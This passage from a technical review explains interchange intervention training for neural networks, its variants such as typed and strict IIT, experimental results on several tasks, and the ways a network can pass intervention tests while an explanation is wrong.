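Both guarantees concern all pairs of inputs, but training covers very few of them. For a task of judging whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, Geiger and colleagues had 500,000 training examples, which make 250 billion ordered pairs. They trained on one million of these pairs, or four in every million. They drew 20 sources for each of 50,000 bases and tried to ensure that ten of the 20 would change the causal model's answer. This precaution is sensible because a network could pass many of the swaps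 in the AND example by ignoring them. In a separate navigation task, they found that how they paired inputs affected performance, and they left the reasons to later work.

An average over sampled pairs can also hide a pattern in the failures. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained GPT-2 small to evaluate "(A and B) or C", using only inputs and answers. They then searched the network for the final answer and found an early location with an IIA of about 78 per cent. In most of the inputs on which the swaps worked reliably, "A and B" was false. The answer is then the same as C, so a location that tracks only C looks as if it holds the answer. If most training pairs in IIT came from such a group, a network could reach a low loss while storing the wrong quantity.

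### One variable at a time

The loss above covers a single variable. When the causal model has several, Geiger and colleagues give each its own loss and *marginalise out* the others, which means folding them into the remaining equations so that they no longer appear. Zero loss then shows that each one-variable version of the causal model is an abstraction of the network. The full causal model also predicts what happens when two variables take values from different sources at once.

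A network can satisfy the first requirement and fail the second. For example, an AND network could keep a spare copy of both inputs outside the aligned units and output false whenever both aligned units differ from the copy. Swapping one unit's value can never make both differ, so the network passes all 32 tests. But if the base is (false, false) and both units are set to true, the network outputs false where the causal model outputs true.

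The full check requires a lot of computation because there are so many combinations. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues use a task with 81 possible inputs and two intermediate variables. Checking each variable alone requires 6,561 combinations of base and source, while checking swaps of both from separate sources requires 531,441. Lorenz and Tull's definition of interchange abstraction covers such joint swaps, for any number of separate groups.

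Huang and colleagues partly address this by swapping several letters at once during training, up to eight in their simpler tasks and up to 64 in another, though all the new letters in a given swap come from one source. This would catch the imaginary AND network. Another remedy is to train on swaps of the unaligned units too, as *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) does in a stricter version of IIT discussed in the section on misleading passes.

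### Swapping between variables of the same kind

One of Geiger and colleagues' tasks uses a grid of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit is a pointer to the answer. If it is 0 to 3, the answer is the top-right digit; if it is 4 to 6, the bottom-left; and if it is 7 to 9, the bottom-right. The causal model has one variable for each digit, and the designers align each variable with a quadrant of an early layer of an image network.

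Ordinary IIT does not fully determine what the pointer's quadrant encodes. The pointer matters only because it selects one of three positions, so the network could merge 0, 1, 2 and 3 into one internal state and still pass every swap of that variable. It would then be wrong to explain the quadrant as encoding a digit, because it would encode only which position is selected.

*Typed* IIT closes this gap by also swapping values between different variables of the same type. The training program copies the state of one quadrant in the source run into any quadrant in the base run, and the causal model makes the corresponding swap to supply the target output. Suppose the state of the source's pointer quadrant is copied into the base's top-right quadrant, and the base's pointer selects the top right. The network then has to output the exact digit from the source's pointer quadrant, so that quadrant's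 state must encode the digit in a form that works in every quadrant.

Typed swaps also create combinations that the training data lack. The training set contains no grid with a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right. An ordinary swap takes its top-right value from the top right of another training grid, so it can never put a 2 there. A typed swap can take a 2 from another corner. Performance on unseen combinations depended heavily on this, as the next section describes.

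Huang and colleagues use typed swaps for letters. In a string-reversal task, the base "abc" should give "cba", but if its last letter takes the value of the first letter of "def", the target becomes "dba". The swaps cross positions because the researchers wanted a representation of the letter alone, and swaps between the same positions would teach the network a letter together with its position. They gave each letter in a token 16 of the 512 numbers at that position in the network, with room for up to 16 letters, and left the other 256 numbers free for everything else. After training, the vectors for each letter formed recognisable clusters, while vectors from the same places in the ordinary model did not.

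Typed IIT requires more of the network than the causal model does by itself. A network could store the digits in four different codes, one per quadrant, and still have the causal model as an exact abstraction. Typed IIT rules that out, but it requires the designer to align the variables with groups of units that are the same size and could plausibly share a code.

### Why not train a probe, or make new inputs?

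A designer who knows the causal model could use that knowledge in simpler ways, and Geiger and colleagues compare IIT with two of them.

In *multi-task training*, the network learns the task while a linear probe, a small classifier, learns to predict each variable from its aligned units. The probe's errors also change the network's weights. This encourages the network to store the variable in those units, but does not require later layers to use it. In the AND network before its update, the first unit is at least 0.45 when the first input is true and at most 0.05 when it is false. A probe with a threshold of 0.25 reads that input perfectly, but six swaps still fail.

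The two losses also update different weights. The probe loss updates only the probe's own weights and the network weights below the units it reads. IIT also updates the weights above the swap, which is why the bias and output weights changed in the AND example. Both losses can be used together, and Geiger and colleagues often got their best results that way.

*Data augmentation* means making new training examples from old ones. In the digit task, the researchers pasted a quadrant of one image into another and used the causal model to label the result. This resembles an interchange intervention, but it changes only the input, so any internal process that gives the right output will satisfy it. Augmentation can't add any examples for the AND network, which already classifies all four possible inputs correctly. None of those inputs produces the problematic state, 0.45 in the first unit and 0.50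 in the second. In the sentence task, augmentation produced networks with nearly perfect answers but very low IIA.

### What the designer has to know

IIT takes the causal model as given. Training pushes the network towards that model even if it is wrong, as Esponera and Cinà (2025) point out in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*. Huang and colleagues add that training is likely to amplify any bias in the causal model.

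The glucose study shows how such errors can arise. Esponera and Cinà used an established simulator of blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes, whose equations describe gradual change over time. Their network predicts blood sugar at a later time in a single step, so they compressed the time dimension. This left two feedback loops, which IIT does not allow in a causal model, so they deleted the terms that caused them. The amended simulator gave noticeably different blood sugar values, though they judged the differences clinically safe. A network that matched it perfectly would also reproduce these known inaccuracies.

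In practice, the IIT loss fell throughout training but never reached zero, so the match was imperfect. Because each variable has its own loss, Esponera and Cinà could see that the match was worst for glucose in the blood plasma, in the tissues and under the skin. Even when training falls short, a designer can use these separate losses to see which parts of the explanation to trust least.

A task can also have more than one correct causal model. For example, "(A and B) or C" always has the same value as "(A or C) and (B or C)", but the two have different intermediate variables. With IIT, the designer chooses which one the network should follow. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) contrasts this with a method in which the learner gets no causal model and must infer how a system is organised from the effects of interventions.

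The designer also has to find a location in the network that works for each variable, and Geiger and colleagues report several that did not. In the digit task, each quadrant of the network had to lie directly above the digit it was meant to represent. They attribute this to convolution, the scanning operation in image networks, which keeps information close to where it entered. An early unit above the top-left digit has little or no access to the bottom-right one, so training cannot make it represent that digit. Layers near the output were also ineffective, perhaps because the network has already mixed the four digits to reach its answer.

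In the sentence task, the variable was the relation between two long phrases, such as "happily eats some stale bread" and "eat some bread". The researchers tried placing it at every second layer of BERT, a 12-layer language model. The first few layers gave lower accuracy, probably because the network needs several layers to combine the words of both phrases before it can represent how they are related. From layer 6 onward, both accuracy and IIA were nearly perfect.

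The architecture has to allow the connections that the causal model requires. Esponera and Cinà built one network from 13 unconnected modules, one for each variable of the simulator. Its predictions barely varied from patient to patient, with or without IIT. A network with modules connected in the same way as the simulator's variables did better, and its errors were lower with IIT than without.

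## Does interchange intervention training improve accuracy?

In 2022 Geiger and colleagues tested IIT on three tasks whose test data contained combinations missing from the training data, and it beat ordinary training on all three. The comparison is a little unfair, because IIT uses the causal model's correct answer for every swap and ordinary training doesn't. Comparing IIT with multi-task training and data augmentation is more informative, because they use the same causal model in other ways.

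### Digits in unfamiliar places

For the digit-pointer task, the researchers used ResNet18, a standard image classifier. The training grids never had a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, a 4, 5 or 6 at the bottom left, or a 0, 7, 8 or 9 at the bottom right, but the test grids did.

| Training method | Accuracy, training grids | Accuracy, test grids | IIA, test grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.10% | 0.00% | 20.60% |
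| Multi-task | 99.64% | 0.00% | 20.50% |
| IIT without typed swaps | 99.41% | 0.09% | 16.88% |
| Data augmentation | 99.40% | 90.90% | 92.00% |
| IIT | 99.60% | 93.93% | 94.85% |
| IIT and multi-task | 99.60% | 96.01% | 96.64% |

Random guessing would score about 10 per cent, so a score of zero suggests that the ordinary network had learned a false rule, presumably that an answer from the top right is never a 1, 2 or 3. Multi-task training did nothing to correct this, since its probes were trained on the same grids, none of which had a 2 at the top right.

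The methods that worked all move digits from one corner to another. IIT without typed swaps does not, and it failed almost completely, even though its network had an IIA of 99.47 per cent on the training grids. A high IIA on familiar inputs is therefore a poor guide to how a network will perform on unfamiliar ones.

Augmentation came within about three points of IIT on both test measures, probably because each aligned quadrant is in a very early layer and depends almost entirely on the pixels beneath it. Pasting a corner of one image into another therefore puts the network in nearly the same state as swapping the quadrant internally. On this task, most of the gain seems to come from training on digits in new places, whether the swap happens in the image or in the network.

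### Commands in a grid world

In the second task, ReaSCAN, a network receives a grid of objects and a command such as "walk to the small red circle", and must produce the correct sequence of moves. The causal model extracts the size, colour and shape from the command, finds the object, computes its horizontal and vertical distance, and produces the moves. Geiger and colleagues aligned the three properties with three 25-unit blocks in the part of the network that processes the command, and the two distances with the two halves of the 100-unit state from which the network starts generating moves.

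There were four test sets. In the first, the commands referred to yellow squares, although the training commands had mentioned yellow objects and squares but never yellow squares. In the second, they referred to small cylinders, which were also absent from the training commands. In the third, the target was to the south-west. The fourth required 11 to 13 moves, while the training examples had required at most 10. The table gives the percentage of sequences that were exactly right, averaged over three runs, and its last column gives the IIA of the best method.

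| What is new | Ordinary | Multi-task | IIT | IIT and multi-task | IIA, IIT and multi-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.98 | 76.91 | 74.12 | 80.37 | 70.73 |
| Size | 41.67 | 39.46 | 65.65 | 74.84 | 75.34 |
| Direction | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 14.72 | 11.79 |
| Length | 5.72 | 9.05 | 10.20 | 25.82 | 8.49 |

IIT clearly beat multi-task training only on new sizes. On new colours the two performed about equally, given that results varied by five or six points between runs, and multi-task training raised IIA nearly as much as IIT did (to 68.42 per cent, against 70.63 for IIT).

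The low scores on direction and length are harder to explain than they look, because swaps can in principle create the missing cases. If the base has a target to the north-west and the source has one to the south-east, swapping in the source's vertical distance gives a target to the south-west, and the causal model supplies the right moves. Yet IIT alone got almost none of these sequences right. Even with both methods combined, IIA on these two test sets was too low for the causal model to usefully describe what the network does on them.

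Geiger and colleagues did not try data augmentation on ReaSCAN, so nobody knows how much of the improvement extra labelled examples would have produced. They also found that the choice of units to align with each variable substantially affected the results.

### Right answers by another route

In the third task, MQNLI, BERT judges how two sentences are related. For example, "every baker happily eats some stale bread" contradicts "some angry baker does not eat some bread". In earlier work, ordinary fine-tuning had reached about 90 per cent accuracy, and BERT only partly represented the relation between the two verb phrases. Geiger and colleagues guessed that teaching it to represent this relation fully would solve the task. IIT brought both accuracy and IIA to nearly 100 per cent, except when the variable for this relation was in the first few layers.

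Data augmentation matched interchange intervention training on accuracy but left interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) very low. The augmentation replaced the verb phrases in one pair of sentences with those from another pair and relabelled the result, which removed the gap between training and test data.

The middle layers of BERT, unlike the early layer of the image network, have already mixed information from many words. Pasting in a new phrase can change the vectors at every position, and nothing in the training requires the relation to end up at the position the researchers chose. The claim that a high IIA needs training on interventions rests mainly on this experiment, since augmentation reached 92 per cent on the digits. The low IIA also applies only to the chosen location, and the augmented network might compute the same relation somewhere else.

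In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in newer language models, including Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. They trained models to report their own internal quantities, such as the activation of a given neuron at a given word. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports closely tracked the natural values. But when the researchers overwrote the activation with a different value, the reports often failed to reflect the change. The reports were no better than chance for late-layer neurons at any word but the last. The models had learned to infer the activation from other signals that usually accompany it.

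The remedy was to overwrite values during training as well. With w setting the balance, the loss was

w × (error on natural values) + (1 − w) × (error on overwritten values) + β × (drift in ordinary predictions).

This fixed most of the failures. It also slightly improved reports of natural values, with larger gains on text unlike the English training data, such as Bengali. The skill did not transfer to neurons or layers left out of training. Tang and colleagues used random values and no causal model of a task, so their method is related to IIT but is not an example of it. Their results support the same conclusion as the MQNLI results, that a network can learn to give correct answers without using the internal quantity those answers are supposed to depend on.

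### Teaching a model its letters

Huang and colleagues tested typed IIT on T5-small, a language model, using tasks that depend on the letters or digits inside its tokens. They compared the trained model with the same model trained normally and with ByT5, a model that reads and writes individual characters.

| Task | Ordinary T5 | T5 with IIT | ByT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a string, familiar tokens | 49.29% | 59.72% | 99.22% |
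| Reversing a string, unseen tokens | 0.25% | 28.01% | 99.09% |
| Converting units, unseen tokens | 65.00% | 67.65% | 84.39% |
| Unscrambling a word, unseen tokens | 2.91% | 72.63% | 74.71% |
| Correcting one word, unseen tokens | 63.21% | 63.91% | 80.08% |
| Correcting a word from its context | 36.59% | 46.55% | 33.66% |
| Word search, unseen tokens | 24.07% | 61.27% | 68.62% |
| Word search, overlapping words and reworded clues | 64.13% | 64.82% | 57.52% |

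Across the five tests with unseen tokens, IIT added about 28 points on average, with individual gains ranging from less than one point to nearly 70. Some of this improvement came from an extra step at test time. When the IIT model's input contained an unseen token, the researchers substituted familiar tokens and overwrote their letter slots with the average vector for each letter of the new word. This makes the comparison uneven, because the ordinary model has no letter slots to overwrite. But the step also shows that the internal structure is useful, since it could hardly work unless the slots held letters in a form that the rest of the network could use.

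On tasks that only move characters around, a model that works directly with characters does much better. IIT did best on tasks where both spelling and meaning matter, but its lead was small. On correcting a word from its context, a version of T5 that reads characters and writes ordinary tokens scored 45.26 per cent, 1.3 points below IIT. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and no training on the task, scored 78.40 per cent on the same test, but only 47.14 per cent on the hardest word search.

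Huang and colleagues' baselines all differ in how they divide text into tokens. None gives the ordinary model the same information about letters without swaps, as multi-task training would, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the swaps from that of the information.

### Blood sugar and an approximate causal model

In the tasks so far, the causal model was correct because researchers had built the task around it or could write down the task's rules. The glucose study by Esponera and Cinà is closer to how IIT might be used in science, where the best available causal model is an approximation. They trained networks to predict blood sugar at four time points after breakfast and tested them on 30 simulated patients, with ten training runs per method.

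With the feedback loops removed from the simulator, IIT gave a lower average error at all four times. The improvement was between 0.4 and 1.3 mg/dL, on errors of 12 to 23 mg/dL. If the runs are independent, each difference is smaller than its standard error and could easily be due to chance. Results also varied less from run to run, with roughly half the spread at 30, 60 and 120 minutes, which is better evidence of a benefit.

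The target values also came from the amended simulator, so a low error here means agreement with a simplified physiology. When Esponera and Cinà used the regular simulator, errors were mostly higher and the effect of IIT depended on the network. IIT lowered the average error at every time point in a network with 256 units per module, but raised the error at 60 minutes from 23.2 to 27.6 mg/dL in one with 128. At 60 minutes, their best network on the regular simulator had a mean squared error of 1,340, compared with 509 for an earlier model that uses physiological knowledge, although the earlier model was tested on only ten of the 30 patients.

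### If the causal model is wrong or incomplete

Esponera and Cinà propose, as future work, giving a network deliberately incorrect knowledge to test how well it performs. Nobody seems to have done this with IIT. The effect can be partly predicted from the loss, and it depends on the kind of error.

Suppose the causal model gives a wrong final answer for some input. If that input is both base and source, the swap changes nothing, but the IIT target is still the causal model's wrong answer. The IIT loss then trains the network to give that answer while the ordinary loss trains it to give the correct label, and their relative weights determine the compromise. In the glucose study, the IIT loss had a weight of 0.75 and the ordinary loss 0.25, which favours the causal model. A designer could at least notice this kind of error, because it would lower accuracy on real data.

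A causal model that gives right answers through wrong intermediate steps is more troublesome. The task loss and the interchange intervention loss do not conflict in this case, so a network can reach both perfect accuracy and perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The causal model then correctly describes how the network works even though its intermediate steps are wrong about the world, and this error lowers neither score.

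*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) analyses a related problem, in which a learner is given a causal graph and has to estimate the mechanisms by experiment. An extra arrow in the graph does little lasting harm, because enough experiments will drive its weight towards zero, but a missing arrow sets a minimum error that no choice of experiments can reduce. This result applies most directly to networks wired like the causal graph, such as the glucose network. A network with other connections could still learn the missing influence from the task data, though training on the IIT targets would discourage this.

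Leaving things out of a causal model need not be harmful if the designer makes no claim about them. The causal model for MQNLI had just one intermediate variable, and BERT had to learn everything before and after it. Gao, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing Diminutive Causal Structure into Graph Representation Learning*, went further and used rules that cover only a small part of a task. One of their rules for judging whether film reviews are positive is that "but" signals a contrast, though only about 5 per cent of the sentences in one of their datasets contain the word.

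Their method trains a small side classifier to detect from a middle layer whether the rule applies. The researchers then alter the classifier's input features, for example by removing "but" and what follows, and change the target to match. On a synthetic three-class task with shifted test data, accuracy rose from 42.99 to 47.32 per cent. Adding the rule as extra labels gave about 42.3 per cent, slightly worse than leaving it out. Replacing the interventions with randomly chosen negative examples gave 45.08 per cent, so about half of the gain did not depend on the interventions. With the method, each pass through the training data took 84 per cent longer on this task and 35 per cent longer on a set of film reviews.

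These changes, which Gao and colleagues call interchange interventions, are looser than those in IIT. The altered features go only to the side classifier, so the network's own answer need not depend on the rule.

### Larger language models

The largest networks in these IIT experiments are BERT, with roughly 110 million parameters, and T5-small, with roughly 60 million. The largest model in Han and colleagues' study of modularity has more than a thousand times as many parameters as BERT. IIT in its full form does not seem to have been tested at anything near that size.

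*Circuit Condensation* (2026) applies parts of the idea to a pretrained language model, training GPT-2 further to concentrate a behaviour's circuit. For the Mary-and-John task, the researchers checked the result against the algorithm proposed by Wang and colleagues. IIA for an intermediate variable, which steers the model away from the repeated name, rose from 64.5 per cent in the unmodified model to 93.0 per cent after this training. IIA for the variable that holds the final answer was 99.5 per cent both before and after, so testing only that variable would have missed the improvement.

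The need for a causal model may be a bigger obstacle than size. Most of the tasks in this section have short, explicit rules, and several are synthetic. Nobody can write down the steps for summarising a report or giving useful advice, so IIT has no training targets for those tasks.

Researchers may not need a complete causal model for the easier task of finding a variable in an already trained network. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) introduces a search method for this task and tests it on models including Gemma-2-2B. The method needs neither an executable causal model nor a curated list of base and source pairs. Given the same data and training budget, it performed about as well as an established method that uses both.

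## Can a network pass the intervention test while the explanation is wrong?

Yes, this can happen in several ways. Zero IIT loss guarantees only that swapping the aligned parts, one variable at a time, has the effects the causal model predicts. Unaligned parts may still contribute to the computation. The swaps may put the network into states that never arise in normal use. If someone searched for the alignment after training, the match may be due more to the alignment than to the network. And because the reported score is an average, usually below 100 per cent, it can hide a whole class of inputs on which the explanation fails.

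### Parts that the explanation leaves out

IIT never swaps units that match no variable, so its loss doesn't stop them from affecting the output. Gupta and colleagues, who built InterpBench, make this point with the function 3x + 2. Suppose the causal model computes V = 3x and outputs V + 2. An invented network with units a = 3x, u = x and w = −x, and output a + u + w + 2, passes every IIT swap. On the input 1 it outputs 5. Swapping in the value of a from the input 4 gives 12 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 14, which matches the causal model. But swapping in u from the same input gives 3 + 4 − 1 + 2 = 8 instead of 5, even though u matches no variable in the causal model.

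*Strict IIT* trains on these swaps too. Let U be a part of the network that matches no variable, and y_b the correct answer for the base input. The extra loss is

strictness loss = Σ over b, s of ℓ( y_b, swap(L_θ, b, s, U) ).

The target is the base input's ordinary answer because the value of U should not affect the output if the explanation is complete. For each pair of inputs, training updates the weights three times, once each for the IIT loss, the strictness loss and the ordinary task loss. The corresponding metric, *strict interchange intervention accuracy*, is the share of swaps of unaligned parts that leave the output unchanged.

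If only one unaligned part is swapped at a time, another can still back it up. A later version of the method therefore picks each unaligned part with probability one half and swaps all the chosen parts together. It also adds the three losses into one, which makes training more stable.

Gupta and colleagues trained networks with ordinary IIT to an IIA of 100 per cent and found that many components outside the intended circuit still affected the output. Strict IIT, which adds the strictness loss, clearly reduced these effects. In 14 of the 16 main networks trained this way, swapping any one outside component changed at most about 1 per cent of outputs. The highest figure in the other two was 9 per cent.

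### Networks whose circuits are known

InterpBench was built to test methods for finding circuits. Researchers rarely know the true circuit of an ordinary network, so they can't tell whether a method has found it. The tool Tracr can compile a short program directly into a transformer's weights, so the circuit is known, but most of the weights are zero and the features do not overlap. Gupta and colleagues used these compiled transformers as the causal models and used strict IIT to train new transformers to match them.

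The benchmark has 85 transformers made this way, for tasks such as removing repeated tokens or spotting spam by its keywords. It also has one that follows a simplified version of the circuit for the Mary-and-John task. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main networks until both IIA and strict accuracy reached 100 per cent on validation data. The 69 they added later reached about 99.6 per cent or more on both.

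Even these scores do not show that the circuit can do the task alone. When Gupta and colleagues set every component outside the circuit to its average value at once, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63 to 100 per cent, with a median of about 90. Accuracy fell to zero on one of the two numerical tasks, where an answer counted as right if it was within 0.05. The strictness loss penalises outside components only when their variation changes the output, so they can still make a constant contribution that the rest of the network relies on. Setting an outside component to zero removes this constant. When this was done to one component at a time in one network, at least half of the outside components changed most outputs. Gupta and colleagues add that disabling many components at once can push a network into abnormal states, which would lower accuracy for a different reason.

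They compared the trained networks with ordinary ones in two ways. First, they measured how far apart the weight distributions were using KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. Second, they ran ACDC, an automatic method that prunes connections whose removal has little effect, at a range of thresholds. They then disabled the components it rejected and checked how closely the remaining accuracy followed that of an ordinary network.

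| Similarity to ordinary networks | Compiled by Tracr | Ordinary IIT | Strict IIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence between weights (one task) | 6.87 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Correlation of accuracy after pruning (five tasks) | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Strict IIT networks resemble ordinary networks much more than compiled networks do. But the distribution of weights is weak evidence about mechanisms, because shuffling a network's weights would destroy every circuit without changing the distribution.

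The Mary-and-John networks differ in how sharply the circuit's effects stand apart from those of other components. In the InterpBench version, swapping the median circuit component changed 99 per cent of outputs, and no outside component changed more than 0.1 per cent. In GPT-2 small, swapping a component of the published circuit changed 2.8 per cent of outputs on average, against 0.9 per cent for components outside it, and some outside components had larger effects than some inside. (These figures exclude the first layer's MLP, which has a large effect but an unclear role.) The difference may be partly due to the InterpBench circuit's simpler design, which gives each step its own layer. Still, a method that finds such a clean circuit could do much worse on GPT-2.

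On the 16 main networks, ACDC identified the true connections better than Subnetwork Probing, a method that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier tests, mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, had shown little difference between the two. ACDC was statistically indistinguishable from a version of edge attribution patching that estimates each connection's importance from gradients averaged over several points.

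Nobody knows whether the methods would rank in the same order on ordinary networks, since that comparison would require knowing the true circuits. Subnetwork Probing depends on gradients, and Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect scores. ACDC's lead could therefore partly result from strict IIT.

Extending the benchmark has proved difficult. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, wanted more examples to train a single model to recognise circuits across many networks. They applied strict IIT to 30 more compiled programs and kept only the eight that passed a reconstruction check. The programs were small and their correct circuits were known, so the low yield suggests that strict IIT is still far from routine.

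### States that no input produces

A swap combines parts of the network's states from two runs, and the result may be a state that no real input produces. The AND network described earlier failed on such states. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call these states *divergent* and prove that they are very hard to avoid.

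A layer's natural states are those it enters on real inputs. Swapping individual coordinates between them is certain to give another natural state only if the natural states include every combination of the values that the coordinates take separately. Each of the AND network's two units takes four values, so it would need 16 natural states, but it has four. A disc of natural states with radius r, centred at the origin, also fails this condition. Taking the first coordinate from the rightmost point and the second from the topmost gives the point (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and well outside the disc. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes meets the condition.

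Grant and colleagues also measured divergence in language models under three common kinds of intervention, including interchange interventions. In each case, the altered states were further from the natural states than natural states are from one another.

IIT trains the network to give the right answers in swapped states, but it doesn't ensure that the network computes those answers with the same mechanism it uses on real inputs.

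Some divergence is *harmless*. If a layer has weights W and its input state is a normal part h plus an abnormal part v, the next layer receives W(h + v) = Wh + Wv. When Wv = 0, v has no effect on what the next layer receives. For example, if the layer computes x − y and 2x − 2y, adding 1 to both x and y changes neither result. A layer that responds only to the sign of a number also gives the same output when the number changes from 2 to 5.

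Divergence is *pernicious* when it activates a pathway that is silent on real inputs, or disturbs a balance that real inputs preserve. In one example by Grant and colleagues, a network computes

y = h1 − h2 + ½h3 + ½h4

and answers "yes" if y is positive. On real inputs h1 and h2 are always equal, so they cancel, and the decision depends on h3 and h4. Take two inputs:

| | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | y |
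|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Base, with h2 from the source | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose someone believes that h2 holds the decision. Swapping h2 changes the answer from "yes" to "no", as they would predict, and the swap in the other direction raises y from −1 to 1, also as predicted. The false explanation therefore has an IIA of 100 per cent on these two inputs. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practice, but a tendency of later layers to offset earlier ones, like the counterweights described above, could have a similar effect.

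The strictness test would expose this particular error. If h2 holds the decision, then h3 and h4 match no variable, so swapping them should change nothing, but swapping both together turns y from 1 to −1.

In another of their examples, the researcher takes the average difference between the states for answers A and B and adds it to a state for B. The answer becomes A, but in one of the two cases only because the intervention switches on a hidden unit that is off for every real input of either kind. The altered state can also have effects that appear only in certain contexts. In an extended version of this network, a context signal between 0.75 and 1 produces a third answer after the intervention, though no signal below 1 would normally produce it. The only sure way to find such effects is to test every possible context, which nobody can do for a language model.

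How much divergence matters depends on the claim. In their conference talk slides, Grant and colleagues distinguish finding *a* pathway that does something from finding *the* pathway that does it. The swap of h2 supports only the first kind of claim, because it shows that changing h2 can change the answer.

### Keeping swaps closer to normal states

To remedy this, Grant and colleagues propose adding a loss to *distributed alignment search* (DAS), the standard method for locating a variable in a trained network. DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and learns a rotation of the activations, adjusting it until swaps made in the rotated coordinates have the effects that the causal model predicts.

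Ordinary DAS judges a swap only by the output. The *counterfactual latent loss* also compares the swapped state with a natural one. Suppose that after a swap the state should represent a subtotal of 9 and a third number of 5. The researcher collects real inputs for which both are true and averages their activations to get h_CL. With ĥ for the swapped state, the loss is

½ ‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL).

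The first term penalises distance from the natural average, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. The researcher multiplies this loss by a small weight and adds it to the DAS loss.

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, small weights on the added loss reduced divergence without lowering IIA. Grant and colleagues then tested a modified loss, applied only to the coordinates that carry the variables, on a small network with artificial data. Replacing the ordinary DAS loss with this one cut divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 on their measure, while IIA on unseen classes rose slightly, from 99.7 to 99.9 per cent. When they trained alignments on one group of classes and tested them on another, the modified loss did better than the ordinary one, and differences in divergence accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in IIA on the new group.

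The last result is the most useful because it connects divergence to whether an explanation still works on new inputs. But it comes from an artificial data set, and a swapped state close to the natural average can still activate a hidden pathway. The method also needs real inputs with the required combination of values, so when training data lack certain combinations, as in the digit task, there may be no natural state to compare with. Grant and colleagues used the loss to train alignments, not networks, so its value as an addition to IIT is unknown.

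### When the alignment supplies the match

The more freedom a researcher has in choosing the alignment, the less a successful match means. The split adder described earlier shows why. It computes u = b + c and v = a, and outputs u + v, so it is false that the network adds a and b first. Now give it a third unit, w = b, that no later part of the network reads. The explanation is still false, but the activations can be translated into three new coordinates:

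S = v + w, C = u − w, and w itself.

For the base input 1, 3, 5, the units are u = 8, v = 1 and w = 3, so S is 4 and C is 5. For the source input 4, 5, 6, S is 9. Replacing 4 with 9 and translating back changes only v, which becomes 6. The translation uses w, an idle unit, to calculate this change. The network then outputs 8 + 6 = 14, as the false explanation predicts, and the prediction would also match for any other numbers.

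Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no restriction on the translation, almost any network can be matched to almost any algorithm in this way. The translation, or *alignment map*, must be reversible and must work layer by layer, but it can otherwise be as complicated as one likes. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as they can for text and digital images.
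- Different inputs always produce different states in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some state that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and units to place the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, these conditions let the alignment map act as a lookup table. Every state identifies its input, so the map can compute the value of any variable in any algorithm for that input. After the swap, it can translate the result into a state that produces the required answer. The original split adder, without w, violates the second assumption. It has the same state on 1, 3, 5 as on 1, 5, 3, so no map could recover a + b from that state.

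Sutter and colleagues tested whether such a map can be found in practice, which the theorem does not guarantee, by using small reversible neural networks as alignment maps. In one task, a network judged whether two statements, "the first pair of objects match" and "the second pair match", had the same truth value. When the alignment maps were rotations, IIA dropped sharply in the trained network's last layer, which would normally suggest that the layer no longer stores the two comparisons separately. The drop disappeared with the more flexible reversible networks, which also reached an IIA above 80 per cent on an untrained network with random weights.

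They also tested Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters on a version of the Mary-and-John task. The causal model had a single variable that recorded the order in which the names appeared. IIA reached 100 per cent in randomly initialised models of every size. In the 410-million-parameter model, the largest alignment map scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Rotations gave more sensible results, with IIA rising roughly as the model's accuracy did.

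The maps failed in two cases. For a causal model that copies the first object, IIA stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map, probably because the maps were too small. And when the training and test sets used different names, the learned map failed on the new names. This second failure suggests that researchers should test alignments on inputs that differ in kind from those used to find them, because a map that works like a lookup table should fail on inputs missing from the table.

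Another safeguard is to allow only linear maps, but these miss anything that the network stores in a more complicated form. Sutter and colleagues call this choice the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Linear maps may miss little in language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that, as of August 2025, nobody knew of a causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, though small recurrent networks do this when they learn to repeat sequences. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* keeps its maps linear for the same reason. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends using non-overlapping groups of variables, checking for influences that the map leaves out, and intervening on several variables at once, but presents these measures as only partial protection.

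Restricting the map to be linear does not prevent this, as the example with the idle unit shows. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a language model that chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. An added neuron records the subject's grammatical gender and has no effect on anything. The intervention swaps the value along the direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb. This turns half of any difference in the neuron's value into movement along the verb direction. If the neuron's values are large enough, changing the source from "man" to "woman" changes "is" to "are", and the model appears to use gender to choose the verb.

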